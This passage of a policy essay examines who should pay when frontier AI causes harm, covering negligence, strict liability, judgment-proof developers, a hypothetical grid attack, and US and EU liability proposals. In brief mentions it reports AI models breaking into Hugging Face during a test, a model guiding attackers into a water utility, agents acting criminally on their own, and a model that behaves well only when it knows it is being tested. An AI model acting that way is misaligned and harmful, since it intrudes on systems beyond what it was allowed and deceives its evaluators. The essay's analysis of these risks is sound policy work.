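Delaying a technology can also lead to deaths. CEI's *Precaution (Of A Sort) Without Principle*, from a group that campaigns against regulation, argues that most technologies that brought new risks also reduced much greater ones, citing air bags, blood transfusions and MRI scans. It adds that people overestimate risks that are unfamiliar, potentially catastrophic or outside their control. That is nearly the opposite of Sunstein's claim that people underrate catastrophic losses. Both could be right if people overestimate dangers in the news and underestimate those they have never imagined. CEI's examples are a weak guide to the worst case, because a faulty air bag can't kill people in another country. They are better evidence that a long general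 pause on AI would also harm people, even though nobody could identify them.

Governments can also use speculative harms as a pretext for control. Mill warned that the power to prevent crime is easier to abuse than the power to punish it, because almost any freedom makes some crime easier. He cited a prohibitionist who claimed that the alcohol trade violated his right to security by creating social disorder. A government could make a similar claim about AI and demand a record of everything people ask a chatbot, in case one of them is planning an attack. Unlike the register of poison sales that Mill accepted, this would be a record of people's private thoughts. Rules about what developers must test before release carry less of this danger than rules about what users may ask.

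AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) objects to one kind of regulation, not to all compulsion. It argues that general frameworks derived from the precautionary principle suit older "big data" systems but not models like ChatGPT, and it prefers case-based rules for specific applications. Such rules make sense for a medical assistant, because a health regulator can judge how doctors will use it. They would have done little to protect Hugging Face, because OpenAI's models broke in during a test, not while a hospital or bank was using them.

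### A test for compulsion

These arguments suggest a test that both sides could use. Compulsion is justified when people face a serious risk they have not agreed to, they have no adequate private remedy, and the proposed measure is likely to do better than no measure.

A business that buys a bookkeeping assistant and loses money through its errors would normally fail this test, because it chose the product and can sue under its contract. Hugging Face did not agree to the intrusion, but the company responsible could afford to compensate it. The chance of a larger breach is therefore a stronger argument for a new law than that intrusion is. An early release with a 0.1 per cent chance of a $10 trillion disaster easily meets the first two conditions.

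People will disagree most about the last condition. Fletcher would judge a liability rule by whether it gives victims what they are owed, even if it makes no developer more careful. Demsetz would count the rule's costs and consider how courts would actually apply it. Neither approach requires proof that a disaster is coming, but a legislator still has to defend each measure separately. A law requiring developers to file safety plans would probably fail if the government had no staff to read them.

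## When does the threat of being sued make developers careful enough?

Liability requires fewer new laws and institutions than the other measures, because courts already order companies to pay for harm they carelessly cause. The threat of a lawsuit makes a developer careful enough if the developer expects victims to trace the harm to it and sue, could pay the damages, and has a roughly accurate idea of the danger. These conditions usually hold when a model could cost one customer $10 million, but all of them may fail when a model could cause a trillion-dollar disaster.

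A developer that has to pay for the harm it causes will take a precaution if it costs less than the damages it can expect to avoid. Suppose, for illustration, that a fault in a model has a 5 per cent chance of closing a port, which would cost shipping companies $100 million. Extra testing would cost $2 million and reduce the chance to 2 per cent. If the developer has to pay for any closure, testing saves it $3 million in expected damages, so it tests. If testing cost $4 million, the developer would not test, and this would be reasonable for society too, because the testing would cost more than the expected losses it prevented.

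This depends on damages being as large as the harm. If courts awarded only half the loss, testing would save the developer $1.5 million, so it would skip even the $2 million test. Awards for deaths can fall short. In the AXRP interview, Weil says that they leave out what the victim's life was worth to the victim. This is a large part of why awards tend to be lower than the roughly $10 million per life that regulators use.

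The economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) provides a standard way to choose between lawsuits and safety rules. The choice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the company responsible could pay for the harm, whether it might never face a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run. Shavell concludes that liability suits typical accidents, but the law should directly constrain activities with serious hazards to health or the environment. In his formal version, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), neither approach is always better, because regulators lack knowledge and companies may not pay for all the harm they do.

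For frontier AI, developers' knowledge favours liability, and so, less clearly, do its running costs. But developers' limited wealth and the chance that they will avoid a lawsuit count against relying on liability for the largest harms.

### Knowledge and running costs

A frontier developer usually knows far more than a regulator about how its own model works. Weil told AXRP that the key advantage of liability is that the government doesn't need to know which precautions work. If a law required developers to test a model on 500 dangerous questions, a developer whose model passed would have no legal reason to fix a danger the test missed. It would have a reason to fix it if it expected to pay for the resulting harm. Weil accepts that even the leading developers don't know how to build safe systems, so he wants them to wait, for instance until researchers have better tools for understanding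 what happens inside a model.

In comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Weil and Arnold (2025) argue that liability also needs less political agreement than detailed rules do. A legislator who thinks an AI disaster is very unlikely can still agree that a company which causes one should pay.

To tax risk, a government would have to estimate the danger in advance. For a release that might cause a $10 trillion disaster, the right tax would be $1 billion if the chance is 0.01 per cent and $10 billion if it is 0.1 per cent. Weil and Arnold think nobody can measure AI risk well enough to set such a tax. A court has to measure only the harm that happened, though it must also judge developers' precautions if they owe damages only for carelessness. Shavell (2011), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, finds that liability creates better incentives than a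 tax. He would use a tax only to make up for the chance that nobody sues.

Developers don't know everything that affects the risk, though. A company can study what its model tells people about pathogens without knowing which groups are trying to make them or how quickly hospitals could respond. Intelligence agencies and health officials may know more about both. The threat of damages gives the developer a reason to ask them, but these officials may not be free to answer.

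Lawsuits cost little as long as nothing goes wrong, because courts spend money only after a harm. Inspectors have to be paid every year, so a safety agency with an annual budget of $200 million would cost $10 billion over 50 years even if no disaster ever came close. Weil and Arnold also think excessive litigation is least worrying for extreme risks, because the events that would justify a claim are rare and easy to recognise.

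The comparison could reverse after a disaster. If 20 million households each had a claim that cost $5,000 to process, the legal bill would be $100 billion. Weil himself says that lawsuits work well for concentrated harms, such as a car hitting a pedestrian, and that a tax may be better for pollution that affects many people. Courts could save money by handling similar claims together, but they would still have to decide what each household had lost.

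### Can the developer pay?

A judgment-proof company, meaning one that cannot pay for all the harm it causes, leaves its victims short of money after a disaster and has less reason to prevent one. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who could cause $100,000 of harm. That person will treat the accident as if it would cost $30,000, because a court cannot take more than they have.

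Let $L$ be the harm, $W$ the most that the developer can pay, and $p$ the probability of the disaster. Society's expected loss is $pL$. The developer's expected payment is

$$p\times\min(L,W)$$

where $\min(L,W)$ means whichever of the two amounts is smaller. Now suppose a safeguard costs $c$ and lowers the probability from $p_0$ to $p_1$. Society gains from it if $(p_0-p_1)\times L$ is more than $c$. The developer gains only if $(p_0-p_1)\times\min(L,W)$ is more than $c$.

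Suppose a $500 million safeguard cuts the chance of a $1 trillion loss from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent. It saves society an expected $1 billion, twice what it costs. But a developer worth $300 billion can't pay more than that in damages, so the safeguard saves it only an expected $300 million and it doesn't buy it. This assumes that the developer would be liable even if it had been careful. Shavell finds the problem less severe if careful companies escape liability.

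The gap between society's interest and the developer's grows with the size of the disaster. The table shows the value of the same reduction in risk for four sizes of harm.

| Harm | Expected loss that society avoids | Expected payment that a $300 billion developer avoids |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| $300 billion | $300 million | $300 million |
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | $300 million |
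| $10 trillion | $10 billion | $300 million |

The developer is right not to spend $500 million on the safeguard if the harm would be $300 billion or less. If the harm would be $10 trillion, the safeguard is worth $10 billion to society, twenty times its price, but the developer still turns it down. Only a company with more than $500 billion to lose would buy it.

A developer in this position also has no financial reason to limit the damage from a disaster that would bankrupt it anyway. Suppose an emergency shutdown system would reduce the damage from $1 trillion to $400 billion. If the disaster has a 0.2 per cent chance of happening, the system is worth $1.2 billion to society but nothing to the developer, which would lose its entire $300 billion either way.

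Limited wealth can even lead a company to enter a business it should stay out of. Shavell describes an electricity company with $100 million of assets that decides to build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars of losses. A start-up might likewise release a model that no company would release if it had to pay for all the harm the model caused.

A small effect works in the opposite direction. A company ruined by a disaster would have lost the money even if it hadn't spent it on safety, so safety effectively costs the company slightly less than its price. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) repeats Shavell's observation that this effect matters less when the disaster is unlikely. In the example, it reduces the effective cost of the safeguard from $500 million to $499.5 million.

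### Do large companies have enough to lose?

The best reply to the judgment-proof argument is that some developers are very rich. Trout concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could almost certainly pay $20 billion in damages, since each had net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars in 2025, but that many start-ups plausibly could not. He was unsure about OpenAI, which might have raised the money from its investors or gone bankrupt if they lost confidence.

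The result surprised Trout, who had treated inability to pay as the industry's main problem. He now thinks the race for market share matters at least as much. He guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk, the heads of OpenAI and xAI, would not act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of a major accident.

Trout chose $20 billion because it is about the most that commercial insurers would cover, but an AI disaster could cause far more damage. His analysis gives good reason to think the richest companies would take a $20 billion claim seriously. It is harder to show this for a trillion-dollar disaster, but a larger company still has more value to lose. A company worth $2 trillion would buy the $500 million safeguard if its owners expected the disaster to wipe out more than a quarter of that value.

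A developer's owners could often lose much more than its victims could collect. If a disaster bankrupts a developer worth $300 billion, its owners lose all of that, but the victims might collect only $20 billion. Much of the developer's value was expected future profits, which disappear with the company. Trout notes that the start-ups' assets are mostly things like algorithms, brands and staff, and that California does not enforce non-compete clauses, so the staff can leave for a rival. The threat of liability could therefore deter a developer quite strongly and still leave its victims with very little.

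Shareholders also have limited liability, so they are not personally responsible for the company's debts. An investor who paid $1 billion for shares can lose that $1 billion but no other assets. A large company can use the same rule to protect itself by putting a dangerous project in a subsidiary with few assets or buying the work from a small supplier. Trout reports strong evidence of the judgment-proof effect from environmental cases. One of the studies he cites, by the economists Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins (1990), found that large firms preferred small suppliers with few assets for inputs that were dangerous to make.

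A similar division of labour could develop in AI if large developers left the riskiest applications to start-ups. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) already describes AI legal services as a classic judgment-proof problem, because early-stage companies with limited funds often provide them. Shavell suggests extending liability to parties that have their own money and some control over the company that causes the harm. That would work well for a parent company that approves its subsidiary's releases, but it would do less to make a model safer if the extra defendant were a pension fund with a small shareholding.

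Start-ups have another reason to discount the threat of damages, because releasing late could put them out of business. Suppose a $60 billion start-up believes that delaying a release by six months would raise its chance of failure by 5 percentage points, an expected loss of $3 billion. The delay would also remove a 0.1 per cent chance of a ruinous lawsuit, but this would save the company only $60 million in expectation, so it releases on time. Larger damages would not change the decision, because the company cannot lose more than the $60 billion it is worth.

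### Would anyone sue, and would they win?

A developer that could pay may still be careless if it expects not to have to. Economists had often treated this as the same problem as insolvency, and Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, propose separating the two. Insolvency weakens deterrence only for harms larger than the company's wealth, while a chance of escaping a lawsuit weakens it for harms of every size. If $q$ is the probability that victims sue and win, the developer's expected payment falls to

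$$q\times p\times\min(L,W)$$

If the $300 billion developer has a one-in-two chance of escaping liability, the safeguard in the example saves it only $150 million. For a small harm, courts could make up for this by doubling the damages, but doubling a $1 trillion award would have no effect on a company that can pay only $300 billion.

Victims first have to find out whose model was involved. Weil and Arnold expect this to be usually feasible, unlike with climate change, where emissions from countless sources mix in the atmosphere. The Hugging Face breach only partly supports their prediction, because OpenAI itself named its models as the source. A developer that expected a $100 billion claim would have a stronger reason to keep quiet. If an attacker downloaded a model and ran it on their own computers, the developer might have no record of the attack.

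A victim who can identify the models an attacker used may still be unable to prove that any one of them caused the harm. Suppose an attacker consulted chatbots from five developers while making a pathogen, and investigators conclude that each was equally likely to have supplied the crucial step. Courts traditionally require a victim to show that a defendant more likely than not caused the loss. The chance is only 20 per cent for each developer, so none of them pays, and developers who foresee this have little reason to prevent such attacks. A court could restore the incentive by charging each of them 20 per cent of the loss. American courts have sometimes done something similar by dividing damages by market share. But a developer could still argue that the attacker would have succeeded without any chatbot, or that only the attacker should be legally responsible.

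Weil told the AXRP host he thinks that if one company trains an AI system, a second adapts it and a third sells it, victims could potentially sue all three. In states with joint and several liability, victims can collect the full amount from any one of the companies responsible, which can then seek contributions from the others. This helps victims if the company that adapted the system is bankrupt and the one that trained it is not. Other states limit each defendant's payment to its own share of the fault.

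*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) describes a 2026 Colorado law that divides fault between AI developers and deployers according to how much each was to blame. The law applies only to discrimination claims over important decisions that automated systems have influenced, so it would not settle who pays for a cyberattack on a power grid.

Splitting liability between companies can weaken deterrence. Suppose a developer and a deployer would each pay half of any loss, and a $30 million safeguard would prevent $50 million of expected damages. Each company would save only $25 million, so neither would buy the safeguard alone. They could agree to split the cost, and contracts between AI companies often settle who bears which risk. Weil and Arnold would give companies wide freedom to divide risk among themselves, except where the harm falls on outsiders.

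A victim who knows whom to blame may still choose not to sue, as Hugging Face did. Others may lack the money for a long case, or may each have lost too little to make one worthwhile.

Delay weakens the threat further. If a developer discounts future costs at 10 per cent a year, a dollar of damages due in ten years is worth about 39 cents today, and the $300 million saving in the example shrinks to about $116 million. A court can correct the company's calculation by adding interest to the award, but this does not change the incentives of a manager who expects to have left by then.

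### What if the developer misjudges the danger?

How careful liability makes a developer depends on the developer's own estimate of the risk. Suppose the $300 billion developer believes the chance of disaster is a tenth of the true figure, and so thinks the safeguard would cut it from 0.02 to 0.01 per cent. It would then expect to save only $30 million by spending $500 million. Even a company that could pay the whole $1 trillion would expect to save only $100 million if it underestimated the risk by as much.

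Trout thinks overconfidence is common in a young industry with many venture-backed start-ups. He cites reports that leading companies rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities, or finished them only after release, as evidence that developers neglect catastrophic risks. Those companies could already be sued for negligence, so the threat of liability did not prevent this. The reports do not show whether the companies underestimated the danger, expected to avoid paying damages, or cared more about beating their rivals.

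According to Weil and Arnold, one advantage of liability is that it can create incentives even when people dispute the risk, since a company pays only if the harm occurs. This makes liability easier for sceptics to accept, but also less effective at changing their behaviour. A developer that is sure a disaster will never happen can accept unlimited liability for it without taking any extra precautions.

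Courts also make mistakes, but these matter less if they average out. Weil told AXRP that juries need not calculate risks precisely as long as they are not systematically biased, because developers respond to what they expect to pay. He was discussing punitive damages, but the point also applies to ordinary awards. If a developer causes $10 billion of harm and juries are equally likely to award $5 billion or $15 billion, the average award is correct. But a company with only $10 billion would pay either $5 billion or $10 billion, which averages $7.5 billion. Even unbiased errors therefore weaken the deterrent when an award could exceed what the company has.

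Courts can also learn from one case to the next. They decide after a harm has happened, and Weil and Arnold point out that they then have a fuller record than a legislator could have had beforehand. Judges could learn from a series of small accidents which precautions work, and other developers could learn how much they might have to pay for carelessness. This helps most with dangers that cause minor accidents before major ones. For example, an AI agent that breaks into four accounts may reveal a weakness that could later affect four million, but an engineered pandemic might not be preceded by a smaller one to learn from.

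Judges learn only from the disputes people bring to them. No court will decide how much OpenAI owed Hugging Face. The public interest group that sued could win an order forbidding another such breach without any judge setting damages for this one.

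## Should developers pay only when at fault, or whenever their systems cause catastrophe?

Developers' fear of lawsuits also depends on what victims have to prove. Under negligence, a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Product liability, the law on defective goods, falls between the two. The case for strict liability is strongest where serious danger remains even after a developer has taken reasonable care. But victims would still have to prove that the model caused their loss, and a developer too poor to pay in full might take less care than it would under negligence.

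A hypothetical case shows how the liability rules differ. A criminal gang subscribes to a coding service that a start-up runs on a frontier developer's model. The gang claims to be testing a client's defences. The model finds a way into a power company's control system, and a region loses electricity for six days. The outage costs $6 billion and kills 120 people, including a man whose home ventilator stopped. The gang is abroad and has no money that a court could reach.

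Attackers have already tried something similar. A witness from the security company Dragos told a Senate hearing in September 2026 that a model had guided attackers into a water utility's control network, according to a Taiwanese news report (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*). The attack involved more than 2,800 attempts to get past the network's logins.

### What would the man's family have to prove?

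To win a negligence claim, the family would first have to persuade a court that the developer owed a duty of care to a stranger. American courts are often reluctant to hold one party responsible for another's crime, but they are more willing if the crime was foreseeable. The family would then have to identify a lapse, such as letting new customers use the model for hacking without checking who they were. Lawfare notes that courts treat failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. Finally, the family would have to show that the missing check would have prevented the harm. If the gang could have passed it with a forged letter, the claim would fail even though the developer was careless.

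A product liability claim requires proof that the model was defective. Bystanders can bring one, just as a pedestrian can sue over a car's faulty brakes. But according to the Future of Life Institute (2026), courts are unsure whether AI models count as products. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a case about a teenager's suicide, the court accepted that a chatbot app could be a product, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. That ruling allowed the claim to proceed but did not decide whether the chatbot was defective.

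If the alleged defect is in the design, many states also require evidence of a reasonable alternative design. The family's expert might show that a filter on commands to industrial equipment would have stopped the gang. If nobody could have built such a filter without also blocking legitimate engineers, the family would probably lose. Product liability for design defects can be close to negligence, although people often describe it as strict.

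Under strict liability for an abnormally dangerous activity, the family would not need to show that the developer was careless or that a better design existed. It would still have to prove that the model caused the outage and that the death was the kind of harm that makes the activity dangerous.

| Rule | What the family must prove, besides its loss | If the developer took all reasonable care |
|---|---|---|
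| Negligence | The developer owed a duty of care, and its carelessness led to the outage | It pays nothing |
| Product liability for a design defect | The model is a product, and its defective design led to the outage | It usually pays nothing |
| Strict liability | The activity is abnormally dangerous, and the model caused the outage | It pays |

None of these rules would reliably help a factory that lost $50 million of sales in the outage but suffered no physical damage. American courts generally reject claims for purely financial losses from people and businesses with no prior relationship to the defendant, partly because one accident can cause so many such losses. If $4.5 billion of the $6 billion were lost sales, businesses would bear most of the cost even under strict liability, unless legislators changed that rule too.

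### Is frontier AI an abnormally dangerous activity?

This legal category grew out of *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), an English case in which water from a mill owner's new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. American courts apply it to activities such as blasting. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, the activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. Under an older version, which many courts still follow, judges weigh six factors, including the activity's value to the community and whether it is in a suitable place.

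A frontier model could do enormous harm, which favours strict liability. A small probability can be a significant risk if the harm would be great enough. It is harder to say whether reasonable care would remove the danger. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic chemical leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner refused to hold the shipper strictly liable because the leak seemed to result from carelessness, which negligence law could deal with.

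His reasoning would weaken the family's case if a simple identity check would have stopped the gang. The Future of Life Institute argues that frontier development remains highly risky "even with safeguards in place". That argument is most convincing for failures that developers don't know how to prevent, such as a model that behaves well only when it recognises that it is being tested.

It is also uncertain whether frontier development counts as common usage. Few companies train frontier models, but many people use them. The *Restatement* treats electricity lines as common even though few companies run them, because they serve almost everyone. A developer could make the same argument about its model. A judge could reasonably decide either way, but a legislature could settle the question by declaring frontier development abnormally dangerous.

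### Why make a careful developer pay?

One reason for strict liability is that the company holds most of the evidence of carelessness. The Future of Life Institute argues that victims cannot prove carelessness when they cannot see the evidence. American claimants can demand internal documents once a case is under way, but the family would still have to know what to ask for, pay experts to interpret it, and show what a reasonable developer would have done in a young industry with few settled standards. Strict liability avoids those disputes, but not disputes over which model the gang used and how much it helped, and the companies hold much of that evidence too.

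Another reason for strict liability is the risk that remains despite reasonable care. If a developer takes every sensible precaution and there is still a 0.1 per cent chance of a $6 billion outage, the expected loss is $6 million. Under a negligence rule, the public bears that loss while the developer keeps the profit. Factkeepers' *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026), an essay republished from The Conversation, favours shifting such risks from society to the companies seeking the revenue.

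Strict liability also affects how widely a developer releases a model. Shavell showed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that both rules can lead a company to take the right precautions, but negligence gives it too little reason to limit a risky activity. For example, a developer that already sells a model to vetted security firms might consider opening it to everyone. The wider release would add $100 million in profit but, even with every reasonable precaution, $250 million in expected harm to outsiders. The careful developer would go ahead under negligence because it would pay for none of that harm, but not under strict liability, where its expected payments would exceed its profit.

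A court could in theory call the wider release itself careless, but courts rarely decide how much of a lawful activity a company should undertake. LawAI, a legal research institute, used the same economic argument in a commentary on SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. LawAI wanted developers to be strictly liable for harms that arise from their systems' unpredictability, in addition to following the bill's safety rules.

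### What could go wrong with strict liability?

Strict liability can prevent releases that would benefit society. In the example, if users and other people gained $200 million from the wider release, the total benefit would be $300 million, $50 million more than the expected harm. The developer would still refuse, because it would receive only $100 million. It could try to charge users more, but it could not charge for every benefit. A hobbyist who used the model to find a flaw in hospital software might report it for free, and the hospital's patients would benefit without paying the developer.

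Strict liability can also make a developer with limited money less careful. The $300 billion developer in the previous section turned down a $500 million safeguard against a $1 trillion disaster, because it would have been liable even with the safeguard.

Under negligence, a developer that bought the safeguard would not be liable. It would avoid a 0.2 per cent chance of paying $300 billion, an expected saving of $600 million, so it would spend the $500 million. But this works only if a court would discover that the safeguard was missing and hold the developer negligent. If victims had less than a five-in-six chance of proving that, the expected saving would fall below $500 million and the developer would not buy the safeguard under negligence either. Hidden evidence is a reason to favour strict liability, and it also weakens this argument against it.

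The fact that the gang attacked the grid may not always protect the developer from liability. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), thieves blew up an explosives storage site near Anchorage to hide their theft. Alaska's supreme court still held those responsible for the site strictly liable, since this kind of crime was foreseeable. Hacking with AI is foreseeable too, especially to a developer that tests its models for that ability. LawAI told senators that existing law would do too little to deter malicious misuse.

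A bigger complication is that the power company may have been careless. If it had never changed the factory-set password on its control system, making the developer pay for the whole outage would weaken the power company's reason to be careful. A court could reduce the power company's claim because of this mistake. The ventilator user made no such mistake, so it should not reduce his family's claim.

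Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the hardest case. Their developer cannot stop a criminal gang from using them by closing its account, and other people can strip out the safeguards. The developer may also earn little from the release. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to ban these models, arguing that they strengthen defences and increase transparency, 葉 reports. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, doubts that they help on balance. A developer that had to pay for every misuse would probably stop releasing its most capable models openly, and researchers who study them would lose access. But developers also have good reason to think hard before publishing a dangerous model, because they cannot recall it.

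Strict liability on its own can give poorer companies an advantage, because they can't pay out more than they are worth. If a release has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing $100 billion of harm, the expected bill is $100 million for a company that could pay in full, but only $1 million for a start-up worth $1 billion. Strict liability might still leave AI in the hands of a few rich companies, since others could struggle to survive a large claim. Rich companies would also gain the advantage if investors, customers or the law required the start-up to have cover for the whole loss.

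### Which company should pay?

In the outage, the developer controlled what the model could do and which requests it refused. The start-up controlled who could open an account. The gang was most to blame but cannot pay. A good rule would let the victims collect from any responsible company that can pay, and then divide the cost according to how much of the harm each could have prevented.

American law does not yet provide a clear answer. Few precedents establish who pays for damage by rogue agents or how careful developers must be, according to Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. Responsibility could be even harder to assign if no criminal were involved, because the main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is difficult to apply to an agent acting on its own. Weil warns that an agent might do something criminal by human standards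 without anybody being legally responsible, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*.

Companies also divide losses through contracts. Business software contracts, including those for AI, commonly cap what the vendor owes a customer at the fees paid in the previous twelve months. Suppose the start-up paid the developer $2 million that year and the victims won $20 million from the start-up. Under such a cap, the start-up could recover at most $2 million from the developer, even if the model was the main cause of the harm.

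The man's family never signed that contract, so the cap doesn't limit its claim against the developer. But the contract might also include an indemnity, a promise by the start-up to reimburse the developer for claims by outsiders. A start-up with $30 million could cover only a tiny part of a $6 billion outage. A large bank that built its own service on the model could cover much more, and the developer would then have less reason to make the model safe.

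These clauses have legitimate uses. A customer may accept a low cap in exchange for a low price, and a company that alters a model may be the right one to pay for any resulting harm. The Future of Life Institute objects that developers push liability onto smaller companies with little ability to test or fix the underlying model. That objection is persuasive if the clauses weaken the developer's incentive to prevent a disaster, or if the liable party cannot afford to compensate the victims.

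### What would the Future of Life Institute's bill do?

The Future of Life Institute's model bill of July 2026 would declare the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous. It would apply to companies that have used more than 10²⁶ calculations in a training run and that control a sufficiently capable general-purpose model. These companies would be strictly liable for all catastrophic harm their models cause, and could not argue in their defense that a model acted autonomously or unexpectedly.

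The power cut would qualify as a significant disruption of critical infrastructure, and the 120 deaths would also qualify on their own. The man's family could sue the developer without proving negligence or a defect. They could not sue the start-up under the bill, but they could still sue it for ordinary negligence. If several frontier developers had contributed to the model, the family could collect the full amount from any one of them.

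The Future of Life Institute's text would also override contract terms that limit these claims or force them into arbitration. It would make other companies' agreements to indemnify a frontier developer unenforceable. Victims would have six years to sue from when they discovered the injury or reasonably should have.

For open-weight models, the developer would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes within five years of release, including those caused by modified versions. Suppose a small company removes a model's safeguards and a gang then uses that version to attack the power grid. The original developer would pay, while the small company would escape liability under the bill because it had not trained anything with 10²⁶ calculations. This gives the developer a reason to consider how easily others could remove the safeguards, but it does little to discourage the company that removes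 them.

Some of the drafting needs work. The right to sue belongs to "any person suffering catastrophic harm", but a harm such as 100 deaths is spread across many people. A court would probably read this to mean anyone hurt in a catastrophe, but legislators could easily say so. It is also unclear whether "all catastrophic harm" includes the factory's lost sales.

The bill would apply to a disaster anywhere in the world if people could access the model from the state that passed the bill. A developer would surely challenge that in court. The civil penalties are also odd, because the state attorney general could seek at most $5 million per violation for a pandemic that killed thousands, while penalties for disrupting critical infrastructure would have no such cap.

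The Future of Life Institute has also drafted a companion bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), which would establish that frontier models are products and their developers are manufacturers. It would list factors for deciding whether a model is defective and allow joint liability among the companies that supply it. Families could sue under it over harms too small to count as catastrophes. Bills in Illinois, New York and other states would also apply product liability to AI, according to MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?*.

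### What has Congress proposed?

The AI LEAD Act would create a federal right to sue over defective AI systems. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed it in September 2025. The bill went to the Judiciary Committee (U.S. Senate, *S. 2937*, 2025). It would let people sue over a defective design, a missing warning, a broken express warranty or an unreasonably dangerous system (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*).

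Some of the liability under the bill depends on fault. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI With New Legal and Regulatory* (2025), which opposes the bill, quotes a provision that makes developers liable for a "failure to exercise reasonable care". The man's family could therefore still lose if the developer had been careful and no safer design was available. But under the bill, the family would not have to argue about whether an AI system is a product.

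Deployers would be liable as developers if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. They would also take the developer's place if it was insolvent or beyond the court's reach. If the frontier developer went bankrupt after the outage, the family could sue the start-up even if it had done nothing wrong. This rule would help victims most if the deployer was a large company, and it would give deployers a reason to avoid developers that might not be able to pay. The bill would override contract terms that unreasonably limit liability, possibly including a twelve-month cap. It would also cover lawsuits filed after enactment, even if the harm occurred earlier.

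Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would go further by making developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, as Stanciuc reports. She released a discussion draft of her bill, the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, on 7 October 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, writes that it would make it easier for third parties to sue. The draft is close to the Future of Life Institute's approach, but it covers harm by AI agents generally, not only catastrophes.

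Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have a narrower plan for hacking. Their AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the federal hacking law and create civil and criminal liability. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions, 葉 reports. An agent's operator would be liable if it knew that the agent would recklessly cause damage. Hawley had earlier described a test of "reckless" design for developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Recklessness is harder to prove than a lack of reasonable care. Under either version, the developer in the power-cut case could defend itself by showing that it was careful.

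LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that at the September hearing, the law professor Paul Ohm recommended strict liability for both developers and deployers when an AI-related cyber incident causes serious injury or death. This rule would cover the man's death but not the factory's lost sales, and his family could sue the start-up as well as the developer.

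Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn released the Trump America AI Act as a discussion draft in March. It combines negligence, strict liability and warranty claims, and would make developers and deployers jointly liable if both contributed to the harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability, Section 230* (2026). Victims would not have to show that a better design existed if the one used was "manifestly unreasonable".

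| Proposal | When would the developer have to pay? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute model bill | Its frontier model causes a catastrophe | Template for state legislatures |
| AI LEAD Act | Its system is defective, lacks an adequate warning or breaks a warranty | Referred to the Senate Judiciary Committee |
| CLAIM Act | Its AI agent causes harm, even if the developer took reasonable care | House discussion draft |
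| AI Agent Accountability Act | It fails to take reasonable precautions against hacking that it should have foreseen | Senate proposal |
| Trump America AI Act | Its system causes harm and the victim proves negligence, strict liability or breach of warranty | Senate discussion draft |

None of these proposals is law. Reports differ on whether the senators have introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote on 1 October that they had, while LaCasse wrote a day later that they planned to. Any bill that the current Congress does not pass before it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

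### What can victims claim in Europe?

The European Union has chosen product liability. In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

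The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. It covers products that companies place on the market after that date, while the 1985 directive still governs older ones. If a country misses the deadline, victims there generally can't sue a private company under the new directive itself.

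If the power cut happened in Europe and the new rules applied, the man's family would have to prove that the model was defective and that the defect caused their loss, but not that the developer was careless. A court could order the developer to disclose relevant evidence and presume a defect if the developer refused. It could also presume a defect if technical complexity made proof excessively difficult and the family showed that a defect was likely. These rules would address much of the hidden-evidence problem without making developers pay for harm from models that had no defect.

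The developer would not owe the family less just because the gang had also contributed to the harm. If both the model and the start-up's service were defective, the family could claim the full amount from either company, and contract terms could not take away that right.

The factory would have no claim under the directive, which compensates only individuals and excludes property used solely for professional purposes. It would have to rely on its country's negligence law. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who published such a tool would therefore not be liable under the directive, but a company that built the tool into a commercial product could be.

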